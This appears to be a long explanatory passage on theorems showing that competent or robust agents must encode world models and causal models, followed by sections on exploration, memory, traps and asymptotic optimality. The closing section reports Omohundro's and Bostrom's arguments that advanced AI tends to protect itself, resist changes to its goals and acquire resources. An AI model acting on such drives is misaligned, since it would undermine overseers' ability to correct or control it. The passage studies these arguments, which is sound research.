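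The transition probabilities that the examiner recovers must come from the policy, even though the examiner's procedure designs the goals and carries out the arithmetic. Richens and colleagues point out that the procedure is the same for every policy and every environment that meets the assumptions, and that the policy is its only source of information about those probabilities. The source is harder to establish when researchers look for models inside neural networks. They often train a second system, called a probe, to read features of the world from a network's internal activity, and it can be unclear whether the model is in the network or in the probe. However, probes may find knowledge that a policy has but fails to act on.

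Richens and colleagues measure competence in the actual environment, so the probabilities they recover must be close to the true ones. If one instead assumes that the policy does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. Older representation theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, show that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences behaves as if it had certain beliefs and maximised expected utility, but those beliefs may be completely wrong.

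### How far the result reaches

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. In reinforcement learning, "model-free" usually describes a training method that doesn't build an explicit model. The theorem applies to any competent policy regardless of its training, so it doesn't rule out such methods, but it implies that if they succeed, the policy will encode a model anyway. Richens and colleagues regard avoiding the difficulty of learning how the world works as a key motivation for model-free methods. The theorem undermines that hope, but it doesn't show that building an explicit model is an easier way to acquire the same information.

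Brooks could accept most of this. He denied that intelligent behaviour needs explicit representations, and a policy that encodes transition probabilities only in its pattern of choices has none. But the theorem contradicts a stronger reading of his view, that a competent agent can leave the information in the world and look it up when needed. Looking at the cup doesn't reveal how often the grip will fail, and the policy has to choose before it can find out.

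A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes an unusual kind of competence. Few people or machines have to choose between at most 70 and more than 70 successful grips. A policy could be excellent at cooking, driving and writing software but bad at such choices, and the theorem would then imply nothing about it. Richens and colleagues think other sets of tasks would probably also suffice, but they leave finding them to future work. Nayebi makes the general point that good performance guarantees only that a policy makes the distinctions its tasks test. Until someone proves a similar result for ordinary tasks, the step from "this system is generally useful" to "this system contains an accurate world model" is plausible but unproven.

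The same caution applies to Richens and colleagues' suggestion that simple goals in a world without second chances could have been enough for animals to evolve world models, without special pressure from complex societies or scarce resources. For this to be true, animals must have faced choices as revealing as the examiner's and chosen well nearly every time. The theorem shows that such pressure would have been sufficient, but only evidence from fossils, behaviour and brains can show whether it existed.

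Richens and colleagues also propose using the procedure for safety. Several schemes for controlling AI systems need an accurate model of the environment, which developers may find hard to build for a domain that a system understands better than they do. Extracting the model from the system's own policy would avoid this problem, and the model would improve as the system became more capable. But the procedure needs a complete list of states and a separate estimate for every transition. The experimental environment had 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, while an environment with a million states and ten actions would have 10¹³. The researchers therefore call for more scalable methods.

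If two features of the state always change together, even an exact table of transition probabilities usually doesn't show which one influences the other. A policy can pursue any goal without knowing this while the environment's mechanisms stay the same, but it may need to know once they change.

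## What changes in the environment require a policy to know

An inspector has records of 100 ponds, in which algae and dead fish tend to occur together:

| | Dead fish | No dead fish |
|---|---|---|
| Algae | 50 | 10 |
| No algae | 10 | 30 |

Algae can kill fish by using up oxygen, and rotting fish can feed algae. Suppose only one of these happens and nothing else links algae to dead fish. The records fit both explanations equally well. Under either one, whichever comes first occurs in 60% of ponds, and the other follows in 83% of those ponds and 25% of the rest.

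The inspector has to use aerial photographs, which show algae but not fish, to guess which ponds contain dead fish. Guessing "dead fish" only where there are algae is right for 80 of the 100 ponds, whether algae kill fish or dead fish feed algae. Then the council starts keeping every pond free of algae, so an inspector who follows this rule always guesses "no dead fish". If algae kill fish, that guess is right 75% of the time and is still the best one. If dead fish feed algae, removing the algae doesn't save any fish, so the guess is right only 40% of the time, and guessing "dead fish" for every pond would be right 60% of the time.

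### Causal models and the 2024 theorem

A causal model consists of a diagram and a set of probabilities. The diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. The probabilities are those of each variable's values, given the values of its direct causes. An intervention replaces the process that normally sets a variable and leaves the other processes unchanged. Keeping the ponds clear is an intervention, written do(algae = none). To predict its effect, we delete any arrows into "algae", fix its value and keep all the other probabilities. The records alone aren't enough for this prediction because they don't show which way the arrow points.

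Richens and Everitt (2024) ask in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* whether a policy must know the causal model to cope with such changes. Transportability theory had already established what causal knowledge learners need when all their assumptions are about causal structure. Neural networks rely on many other assumptions, so they might have been able to cope without that knowledge.

In Richens and Everitt's set-up, an agent observes some of the variables, or none, and makes a single decision. Its utility, which takes the place of reward, depends on the decision and on some of the variables. The policy also receives a description of any intervention that has occurred. Richens and Everitt assume that the decision does not influence any variable that affects the utility, and that no single policy is best for every possible distribution of the variables.

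The policy must cope with all "local" interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables. Such a rule might fix the variable at one value, shift it by a constant or swap its yes and no values. Richens and Everitt exclude rules that depend on other variables because these may make no sense. For example, if algae kill fish, making algae depend on dead fish would create a causal loop. They include random mixtures of local interventions and let an examiner hide observations from the policy.

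They prove three theorems:

- If a policy is optimal after every intervention in this family, its decisions determine the full causal model, both arrows and probabilities, of all the variables that directly or indirectly influence the utility.
- If its regret never exceeds δ, its decisions determine an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The diagram may lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.
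- Conversely, anyone with an approximate causal model can work out a policy with low regret after any such intervention, and for any utility function that depends on the same variables.

The first two theorems hold for "almost all" environments. Exceptions occur only when the numbers are finely tuned. For example, a variable might change the spread of the utility but not its average, in which case it cannot affect the choices of an agent that maximises expected utility.

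### Finding the point where the decision switches

Suppose algae do kill fish, and the inspector knows this, guesses optimally, and earns one point for each correct guess. An examiner who doesn't know which story is true can find out from the guesses alone.

The examiner first withholds the photographs and announces that the council has cleared all the algae. The inspector answers "no dead fish". The examiner now needs an intervention that makes the other answer certain to be right, such as poisoning the fish. The examiner then announces a mixture, in which the council cleared the algae with probability q and otherwise someone poisoned the fish.

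Let h be the probability that a cleared pond has no dead fish. Under the mixture, "no dead fish" is right with probability qh and "dead fish" with probability 1 − qh, so the inspector switches answers at qh = 1/2. The examiner tries different values of q, sees the answer change at q = 2/3 and calculates that h = 1/(2q) = 0.75, which means 25% of cleared ponds have dead fish.

The examiner then repeats the procedure for an intervention that puts algae in every pond. The inspector now answers "dead fish", so the examiner mixes this intervention with one that removes all dead fish. The answer changes at q = 0.6, so the probability of dead fish is 1/(2 × 0.6), or 83%. Since setting the algae from outside moves this probability from 25% to 83%, there must be an arrow from algae to fish. If dead fish fed the algae instead, the examiner would have found 60% both times.

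An inspector with a regret of up to 0.1 points may switch answers slightly too early or too late. In the first test the switch could come anywhere between q = 0.60 and q = 0.73, so the estimate for cleared ponds could be from 17% to 32%. For ponds with algae it could be from 76% to 93%. These ranges don't overlap, so the examiner can still be sure of the arrow. If algae had raised the true probability only from 25% to 30%, the ranges would overlap and the examiner would have to leave the arrow out.

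With more variables, the procedure starts from those that affect the utility directly and works back through their causes, using interventions to hold the others fixed. Richens and Everitt find it surprising that a single decision can reveal so much, including how variables the agent never observes affect each other.

The theorem also implies that no learning method can guarantee good guesses about cleared ponds from the records of the 100 ponds without further assumptions, because those records don't show the direction of the arrow between dead fish and algae. A little more data could be enough, even if it didn't include which of the new ponds had dead fish. If someone removed the dead fish from a large number of new ponds at the outset and algae then grew in only 25% of them instead of 60%, the inspector could conclude that dead fish feed algae.

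### The experiment

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 environments, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They chose the direction of the arrow, the probabilities and the utilities at random. When both options were within the regret bound, the simulated agent picked one at random. Otherwise it took the better one. The procedure was given the utilities and could intervene on the hidden variables, but its only observations were the agent's decisions.

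The procedure found the correct causal structure in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for random guessing, even when the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any intervention. However, the simulated agents' decisions came from the true model, so the experiment tests the extraction procedure but not whether training produces policies that cope with so many interventions.

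### Assumptions that carry the weight

The most important assumption is that the policy knows which intervention has occurred. Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment, and so needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

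They argue that assuming the agent is told about the intervention only makes its job easier. A policy that copes without a description of the intervention could also cope with one, by ignoring it, so any knowledge needed for announced interventions is also needed for unannounced ones. This is valid, but few policies can cope without a description. For example, an inspector with neither photographs nor announcements must treat every pond alike, and so will have high regret either when someone has poisoned all the fish or when someone has removed all the dead ones. Without announcements, a policy has to infer the change from what it observes, for instance by keeping a joint belief about the state and the domain, as in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026).

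The theorem also relies on mixtures with precisely stated probabilities. If the council only ever clears ponds completely, the inspector needs to know whether more than half of the cleared ponds contain dead fish, but not whether the figure is 25% or 40%. Few real policies face a full range of mixtures on every variable, including hidden ones. Richens and Everitt expect that a policy that copes with fewer interventions would still reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove it.

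Some changes fall outside the family. If the records start to include only ponds that someone has complained about, the sample becomes biased even though the ponds haven't changed. The examiner must also know the utility function and have a complete list of the relevant variables, including every common cause. This is a demanding requirement for Richens and Everitt's proposal to extract readable causal models from systems that control things people don't yet understand, such as the plasma in a fusion reactor.

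### Decisions that change the environment

An inspector's guess has no effect on the fish, but in most control problems the policy's actions change the environment. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives the example of a sprinkler controller that knows what month it is. Its utility depends on whether the grass is wet and on whether it ran the sprinkler, which wets the grass. The 2024 theorem excludes such "mediated" tasks, although Richens and Everitt expected that it could be extended to them.

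Ceriscioli and Mohan prove an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). In one of their examples, an agent chooses 0 or 1. Its choice influences a variable B, and it earns a utility of 1 if the choice matches another variable, A. The examiner wants to know whether B influences A. With B set to 0, the agent's choice switches at q = 5/7, so the probability that A is 0 is 1/(2 × 5/7), or 0.7. With B set to 1, this probability is 0.1, so B influences A. The examiner can also use the full model to find the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

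*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), a shorter workshop paper by the same two researchers, gives a version of the proof that needs strong assumptions. The policy must be optimal, and the paper leaves near-optimal policies to future work. The examiner must also know in advance which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and all the probabilities involved. In the sprinkler example, the examiner would have to know from the start how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass, which leaves little to discover except how likely rain is in each month. The procedure recovers causal relations elsewhere in the environment but takes the direct effects of the agent's decision as given.

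### New tasks compared with new domains

Task generalisation means doing well on many goals in one environment, while domain generalisation means doing well when the environment's mechanisms change. In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved a theorem that derives transition probabilities from competence at many goals. They argue that domain generalisation requires strictly more knowledge than task generalisation.

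Suppose a policy manages a pond and decides each week whether to pump in fresh water. Algae and dead fish both develop within the week. The transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal concerning algae, fish or both. But, as Nayebi also notes, they generally don't determine which part of a state influences which. Leaving the pump off might produce the combinations in the inspector's table whether algae kill the fish or dead fish feed the algae. If the council then starts clearing the algae, the old probabilities no longer apply, and the new ones depend on which of these explanations is true.

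Knowing the causal model also helps with new tasks, because the model is enough to work out a good policy for any utility function over its variables (Richens and Everitt's third theorem). A policy that performs well on one utility function under every local intervention therefore encodes the information needed to perform well on all the others, though it may be unable to use that information.

This ordering is clearest when both kinds of generalisation concern the same environment. The two published theorems are harder to order this way because the 2025 theorem recovers the effects of a policy's actions, while the 2024 theorem assumes that the decision doesn't affect the relevant variables, so there are no such effects to recover.

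### Why counterfactuals stay out of reach

Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal modelling, distinguishes three levels of causal questions: what tends to occur together, what would happen after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. Questions of the last kind are called counterfactual.

Nayebi recovers transition probabilities from a policy with low average regret. These probabilities also approximate the effects of the policy's own interventions, but only if choosing an action has nearly the same effect as setting that action from outside. Any difference between the two effects adds to the error.

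Even perfect answers to these questions usually do not determine counterfactuals. Suppose half of all patients recover from an illness, with or without a drug. The drug may do nothing, so that the same patients recover either way. Or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and keep everyone else from recovering. The chance of recovery is one half in both worlds, with or without the drug, so a policy that is optimal for every goal in one world is also optimal in the other. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first world and stayed ill in the second.

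Nayebi notes that the problem disappears if the current state and the action fully determine the next state, because the rule for predicting what an action will do can then also be used to work out what it would have done. In other environments, answering counterfactual questions also requires a model of how chance jointly affects the outcomes of different actions. No level of performance requires a policy to have this model, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and the score depends only on what actually happens.

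Richens and Everitt suggest that causal models extracted from capable agents could support formal definitions of harm, intent and deception. But if a definition of harm depends on whether a particular patient would have been better off without the drug, the model that their theorem guarantees may not contain enough information to determine this.

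## Exploration and memory when the environment is unknown

The pond inspector is told about every intervention, but few policies are. A policy usually has to infer which environment it is in from its own observations, and often it can do so only by acting. To do well in many environments, it must therefore sometimes give up reward to gain information, and it must remember what it learns.

### What information is worth

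Suppose a player has two levers. The safe lever pays 50 cents every time, and the risky lever pays either $1 or nothing. The risky lever is either good, with an 80% chance of paying, or bad, with a 20% chance. The player starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that it is good, so the first pull of the risky lever is worth 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44 cents on average, 6 cents less than the safe lever. Researchers call these problems bandits, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine.

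Each pull of the risky lever also gives evidence about whether the lever is good. A good lever is four times as likely to pay as a bad one, so by Bayes' rule a win multiplies the odds that the lever is good by four, and a loss divides them by four. The odds start at 2 to 3. After a win they are 8 to 3, a probability of 0.73, and the next pull is worth 64 cents. After a loss they are 1 to 6, a probability of 0.14, and the next pull is worth 29 cents.

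A simple plan is to pull the risky lever once, stay with it if it pays, and otherwise switch to the safe one. The first pull pays 44% of the time, so each later round earns 0.44 × 64 + 0.56 × 50 = 56 cents on average. Compared with always pulling the safe lever, the plan loses an average of 6 cents in the first round and gains 6 cents in each later one. It breaks even over two rounds, and over ten it earns $5.48 rather than $5.00. A player who keeps updating after every pull earns even more.

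The value of information is how much knowing more is expected to improve later choices. It grows with the number of rounds left, and it is zero if nothing the player might learn would change a choice. For example, if the initial probability were below 0.2, the risky lever would still look worse than the safe one after a win, so a single trial would have no value, although several might.

All of this requires memory. A player who cannot recall earlier payments has no reason to treat one round differently from another, and any fixed mixture of the two levers earns at most $5.00 over ten rounds. The player only needs to remember the number of wins minus the number of losses, because a win and a loss cancel out in the odds. A belief state is the set of probabilities that a policy should assign to the hidden facts, given its history. Theorists have long known that a belief state is enough for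 acting optimally, but it is harder to establish whether a good policy must have something like one.

### How limited training hides part of the world

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that training on a limited number of environments has the same effect as hiding part of the environment from the policy. A policy may therefore need to explore even when it sees the complete state.

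In one example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure. With enough practice, the robot can read all the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so the map is the better choice in every one of them. But it may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should peek instead.

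The map shows where the otters are, but the robot doesn't know which rule for reading maps is correct, because many rules fit the training maps and disagree about new ones. Ghosh and colleagues therefore describe the test as a partially observed process, which they call the "epistemic POMDP" (partially observed Markov decision process). Each run starts by randomly drawing an environment from those consistent with the training data, according to their posterior probabilities, and the policy doesn't see which one was drawn. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in this process equals its expected return in the test. The best policy for new environments is then the best policy for this process, and in general that policy uses memory.

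A guessing game shows how large the effect can be. The policy sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. Suppose that after training, there is a 0.64 probability that a new picture shows a shirt and a 0.36 probability that it shows a coat.

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | No limit, because 36% of games never end |
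| Random guesses in the best proportion, 4 to 3 | 0.96 |
| "Shirt", then "coat" | 0.36 |

The random strategy is the best one that uses no memory. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each guess with probability proportional to the square root of that guess's posterior probability. The square roots here are 0.8 and 0.6. The last strategy needs to remember only which guesses have failed.

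Standard training methods produce the first strategy because they optimize only for the training pictures. The right label is always available for those pictures, so a policy never needs a second guess. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a network by Q-learning on a set of clothing pictures, it kept repeating its first answer. Two variants, one guessing at random after a mistake and the other working by elimination, did as well as the Q-learning network on the training pictures and better on new ones. *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021) describes the same failure in mazes that the policy sees from above. If the policy misjudges a new maze and walks into a wall, the picture stays the same, so the policy makes the same move again.

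The right amount of randomness in a policy's actions depends on how uncertain the policy should be, so adding some to every action is not a general remedy. A maze-solver, for example, should act decisively in familiar layouts and experiment in strange ones. Ghosh and colleagues prove that policies trained with a generic form of randomness can perform arbitrarily worse than the best policy. They also prove that a policy can be optimal in most of the candidate environments and still do badly in the test, and that the best policy may take actions that are suboptimal in all of them. Peeking is such an action, because in every candidate zoo some way of reading the map leads straight to the otters without it.

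The argument weakens as training covers more environments, because the remaining candidates differ in fewer situations. If one policy is optimal in all of them, it doesn't matter which one is real.

### What a policy has to remember

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that a policy must sometimes remember information that distinguishes between environments. Their policy knows its goal but not which of several environments, or "domains", it is in. Its memory is whatever it retains from the history, and its actions depend only on the memory and the goal. Suppose two domains share a state that any near-optimal policy is likely to reach, but the right actions in that state differ between the domains. Then a policy that is near-optimal in both domains must also have different memories in that state, depending on which domain it is in.

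The theorem measures the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let ρ be the minimum probability of reaching the shared state, γ the discount factor, Δ the gap in value between right and wrong actions there, and ε the most by which the policy's value falls short of the best in either domain. If the policy reaches the state at time t in both domains, the distance between its two memory distributions is at least

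1 − 2ε / (ρ γᵗ Δ).

Suppose ρ = 1, γ = 0.9, t = 10, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.05. A wrong action at time 10 reduces the return, discounted to the start of the run, by at least 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. The policy can lose no more than 0.05, so the probability that it takes a wrong action at time 10 is at most 0.05/0.349, or 14.3%. An action that is right only in the first domain therefore has a probability of at least 85.7% there and at most 14.3% in the second. The state and goal are the same in both domains, so the difference must come from the memory, and the two memory distributions must be at least 0.71 apart. If both domains were equally likely, someone who saw only the memory could identify the right one about 86% of the time.

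The guarantee weakens for later decisions because discounting reduces the effect of late mistakes on the return. The guaranteed minimum distance is 0.18 at time 20, and there is no guarantee from time 22 onwards. The condition on ε is also strict, because it compares the policy with the best policy for each domain, which acts correctly from the first move. A policy that loses a lot of reward while identifying its domain may therefore fail the condition.

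Yamin and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a small grid. A corridor leads to a fork, and the goal is to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In one domain the commands "up" and "down" work normally, and in the other they are swapped. Agents see their position and goal but have to discover the domain by moving. Yamin and colleagues trained each type of agent eight times, for 5,000 episodes each time, and then used a simple classifier to try to predict the domain from the agent's internal activity at the fork.

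| Agent | Success rate | Classifier accuracy after the first visit |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Sees the last three steps | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, positions only | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, positions and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| No memory, told the domain | 1.00 | not reported |
| Recurrent network, told the domain | 0.78 | not reported |

A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next. On the first visit to the fork, the classifier identified the domain no better than chance for any of the four agents that had to discover it, because nothing in the corridor reveals the domain. Once an agent with memory had entered an arm and come back, the classifier could identify the domain almost perfectly.

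These results illustrate the theorem but don't test it. The theorem requires an agent to be near-optimal even on its first visit, which is impossible because no agent can know the domain yet. The success rates also reflect how hard the agents were to train. Always choosing the same arm would succeed half the time, but the agent without memory often failed to commit to an arm at the fork and succeeded only 19% of the time. The recurrent network that was given the domain still failed in 22% of its runs, even though it had nothing to discover. The classifier results are better evidence because they show which information the agents retained.

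A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues applies to memory that can predict how well each action would serve a set of one-step "probe" goals. A decoder can recover from such memory what each action will do next, with an error of at most about twice the prediction error. This result follows largely from the assumption, because the value of a probe goal is by definition a prediction about the next state. In the grid, a decoder using the memory of the positions-only recurrent network mispredicted 17% of moves at the fork, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common result. For the agent without memory, the decoder did no better than that guess.

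Nayebi reaches a similar conclusion from average regret, without assuming that the policy is nearly optimal everywhere. Suppose two patients look the same today, but because their medical histories differ, a treatment has an 80% chance of helping the first and a 20% chance of helping the second. The policy has to bet on whether the treatment will help. If its memory doesn't distinguish the patients, it must bet the same way on both. Betting that the treatment will help has no regret for the first patient. For the second, it wins 20% of the time when the opposite bet would win 80%, so the regret is 0.75 (the 60-point shortfall divided by 80). The average regret over the two patients is 0.375, and randomising the bet doesn't lower it. A policy whose average regret is only 0.01 can therefore confuse such histories in at most about 2.7% of the cases on which it is judged.

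The theorem requires only that the memory distinguish any histories that call for confident and opposite bets. The memory doesn't have to contain explicit probabilities or follow Bayes' rule. Nayebi also shows that such bets alone don't reveal the policy's full expectations, since a policy bets on success whether the chance is 60% or 90%. An examiner can learn more by asking the policy to choose between the treatment and lotteries with known odds. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

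The same theorem has two further consequences. First, a policy with low regret must keep track of any hidden condition that changes which bets are right. Nayebi likens this record to moods and bodily drives, which also influence behaviour across many tasks, but makes no claim about feelings. Second, two policies with vanishing regret on the same tasks have the same memory up to a relabelling, provided neither memory contains distinctions that the tasks don't require.

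A result in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* helps separate what a policy must remember during a run from what it must already know. Suppose an agent gets the same observation in every state, so it is effectively blind. If it is still near-optimal for goals that refer to the hidden states, its first choices reveal the environment's transition probabilities. The agent cannot have learned these during the run, so they must have been part of the policy from the start. The result does not hold if the goals refer only to observations, because a blind agent can then be optimal without knowing anything about its surroundings. Training can therefore build fixed rules into a policy in advance. But if the policy could be in any of several environments, the evidence about which one it is in arrives during the run and is lost unless the policy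 stores it.

The same paper shows that randomness can partly replace memory. For example, suppose two rooms look identical, and an agent must press button A in the first and button B in the second to get out. A deterministic policy without memory always presses the same button and never leaves. A policy that presses buttons at random gets out eventually, and one that remembers having pressed A gets out in two moves.

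### Actions that cannot be undone

In the two-lever game, a bad trial wastes one round, but some trials lose much more. Suppose a robot earns 0.4 per round on a landing with a hatch in the floor. In the room below, it would earn 1 per round with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.7.

If a ladder leads back up, the robot should go down and look. The first round earns 0.3 on average instead of 0.4, but afterwards the robot can stay in a good room or return from a bad one, which earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 per round. Without a ladder, going down earns an average of 0.3 per round for ever, so the robot should stay where it is. It would learn exactly the same thing in both cases, but without the ladder it could do nothing with the knowledge. (The same reasoning gives actions that keep options open a value of their own.)

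The robot that stays on the landing makes the best decision it can but never finds out whether it was right. If the room below is good, the robot falls short of the best policy by 0.6 per round forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal, even in the weak sense, which considers only averages. The robot that goes down satisfies the criterion whether or not the room is good, as the red policy did on the lever machine that broke. Asymptotic optimality therefore requires the robot to go down, even if the chance of a good room is one in a million. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* describes this defect as apparently unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

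### Optimality in the long run

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI, the agent that plans over all computable environments, was weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, he proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can be weakly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, and the key step was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. It stops when another experiment no longer seems worthwhile, although some of its hypotheses may still be wrong.

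Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, observe that a Bayesian agent can fail even when there are only finitely many possible environments, all deterministic, and its prior gives weight to each of them. They prove that optimistic agents, which act on the most favourable hypothesis still compatible with the evidence, succeed for every finite class of environments.

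No deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal, which requires the shortfall itself to vanish and not just its average. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter prove this in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* with a pair of environments. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the policy chooses between "up" and "down". In the first environment, up always gives a reward of 0.5 and down gives none. Each time the policy starts a run of three downs, it loses at least 27% of the attainable value, so a strongly optimal policy never starts such a run after some round T.

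The second environment is identical to the first until round T. From then on, the third down in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every down after it. The policy never plays three downs in a row, so it never discovers this, and its average discounted reward stays at or below 0.5. Playing down from any point onwards would give 0.81. For any policy that stops exploring, there is a similar environment in which it misses a higher reward.

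A policy that randomises can escape it. Suppose it plays down in round t with probability 1/log t, drawing independently each round. The expected reward lost to exploring per round then shrinks towards zero, but runs of three downs, or of any other fixed length, keep occurring forever. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proves that an agent of this general type is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as it looks only a bounded distance ahead. The agent is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in.

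The weak criterion is easier to satisfy because it permits occasional mistakes forever. Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that normally assumes it is in the first environment on a list that is consistent with its history, and acts accordingly. In round t, it has probability 1/t of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t rounds. It explores in only roughly a hundred of its first million rounds, but because the bursts keep getting longer, it eventually tests every alternative that matters. With ordinary discounting, it is weakly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment with probability 1.

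No program can carry out this construction, and no computable deterministic policy could achieve the same result, because for any such policy, some environment computes its next action and rewards only a different one. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that such environments are common, except where the environment contains another learning agent. They also show that if an agent looks ahead in proportion to its age, even weak optimality can be impossible. The agent would have to explore for periods proportional to its age, which would take up too much of its life.

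Thompson sampling is a simpler way to keep exploring. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the expected shortfall of this method converges to zero in every environment of a countable class. On the landing, each draw has a 30% chance of picking the hypothesis that the room is good, so after ten draws the robot has a 97% chance of having gone through the hatch.

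*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that this danger is general. Asymptotically optimal agents must try everything repeatedly, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to cause. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, which the paper calls incapacitation. This is harmless for some agents, such as a chess program, which never had that ability. The theorem for strong optimality assumes that the environment has no "heaven", where near-maximal reward continues forever and the agent has no reason to look for more. The conclusion holds without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

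Long-run optimality is a poor standard for a policy in an environment with traps. A sensible policy leaves some hypotheses untested, so the agent must know in advance which experiments to avoid. Trial and error within a single life cannot supply this knowledge, so it has to come from the prior, other agents, or evidence visible from a safe distance.

### Agents trained across many environments

One source of such knowledge is training in other environments. A policy's average return over randomly drawn environments is its value in their mixture, so training to maximise this average rewards whatever exploration and memory the best policy for the mixture would use. In *Meta-trained Agents Implement Bayes-optimal Agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested whether training finds such policies. They trained networks with memory on many randomly drawn prediction and bandit problems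 for which they could compute the ideal Bayesian solution. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal solutions, and the internal states of the two corresponded closely enough for each to approximately simulate the other.

These problems are tiny. In larger ones, nobody can compute the ideal solution, so researchers compare a policy's results in new environments with those of other policies. Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP this way, a training method based on their argument about hidden environments. LEEP trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy, which can still choose any action that at least one of the four favours.

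LEEP was tested on four video games from Procgen, a collection with randomly generated levels. Policies trained on 200 levels of a game and then played its full range of levels. LEEP did clearly better than PPO, a widely used training algorithm, in three of the games and about equally well in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the maze game, PPO's results on new levels got worse during training and ended below those of the untrained policy. LEEP avoided this decline. Four policies without the penalty did better than PPO but not as well as LEEP.

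The difference between training and test results was also smaller for LEEP in all four games. This means little by itself because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, a policy that acts at random in both training and testing has no gap. The higher scores on new levels are more convincing. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training should allow for uncertainty about new environments. However, it does not test the claim about memory, because LEEP's policies receive only the current image and have no memory.

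XLand, DeepMind's generator of three-dimensional games, produced far more varied environments. In 2021, DeepMind researchers reported that agents trained in XLand could make progress in most unseen games that people can solve, sometimes by moving objects around until a reward appeared. AdA, their 2023 successor, had a larger memory and got several attempts at each new task. It improved between attempts about as quickly as human players and explored in ways that looked like testing hypotheses. Both systems trained on enormous numbers of tasks from the same generator that produced the test tasks, so the tests measured performance on new combinations of familiar elements.

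Memory also mattered in the ARC-AGI-3 games of 2026, which differ more from one another. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher when its harness preserved more of the history than just the model's own notes.

Training over many runs can also teach a policy about traps. If a run ends in disaster, the training algorithm still uses it to adjust the policy, so later runs can avoid a mistake that the policy could not have recovered from within one run. This works only for traps that resemble those in training. The robot will leave a hatch shut if earlier versions of it fell through similar ones, but it will treat a new kind of trap like any other opportunity to learn.

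## Keeping options open and acquiring resources

A robot that drops through a hatch without a ladder can no longer reach anything above it, which is a handicap for almost any task. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources, unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise argued that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis and listed self-preservation, better cognition, technology and resources among these means.

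In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates the thesis into two claims, that these things would be useful to have and that it would be rational to pursue them. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin adds that such arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

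### One end state or a choice of three

Suppose a policy faces two doors. The left door leads to a single end state, where the policy stays forever. The right door leads to a hall, from which the policy can enter any one of three other end states and stay there. Only the end states give rewards, and each one's reward per round is an independent draw from the same distribution, say uniform between 0 and 1. The short delay in the hall doesn't matter.

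Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are behind the right-hand door, so the best one is behind that door with probability 3/4. If a thousand designers each drew a set of rewards and built an optimal policy for it, about 750 of those policies would go right. None of the policies would need to assign value to having options, because each would be built for known rewards and would head for the best end state.

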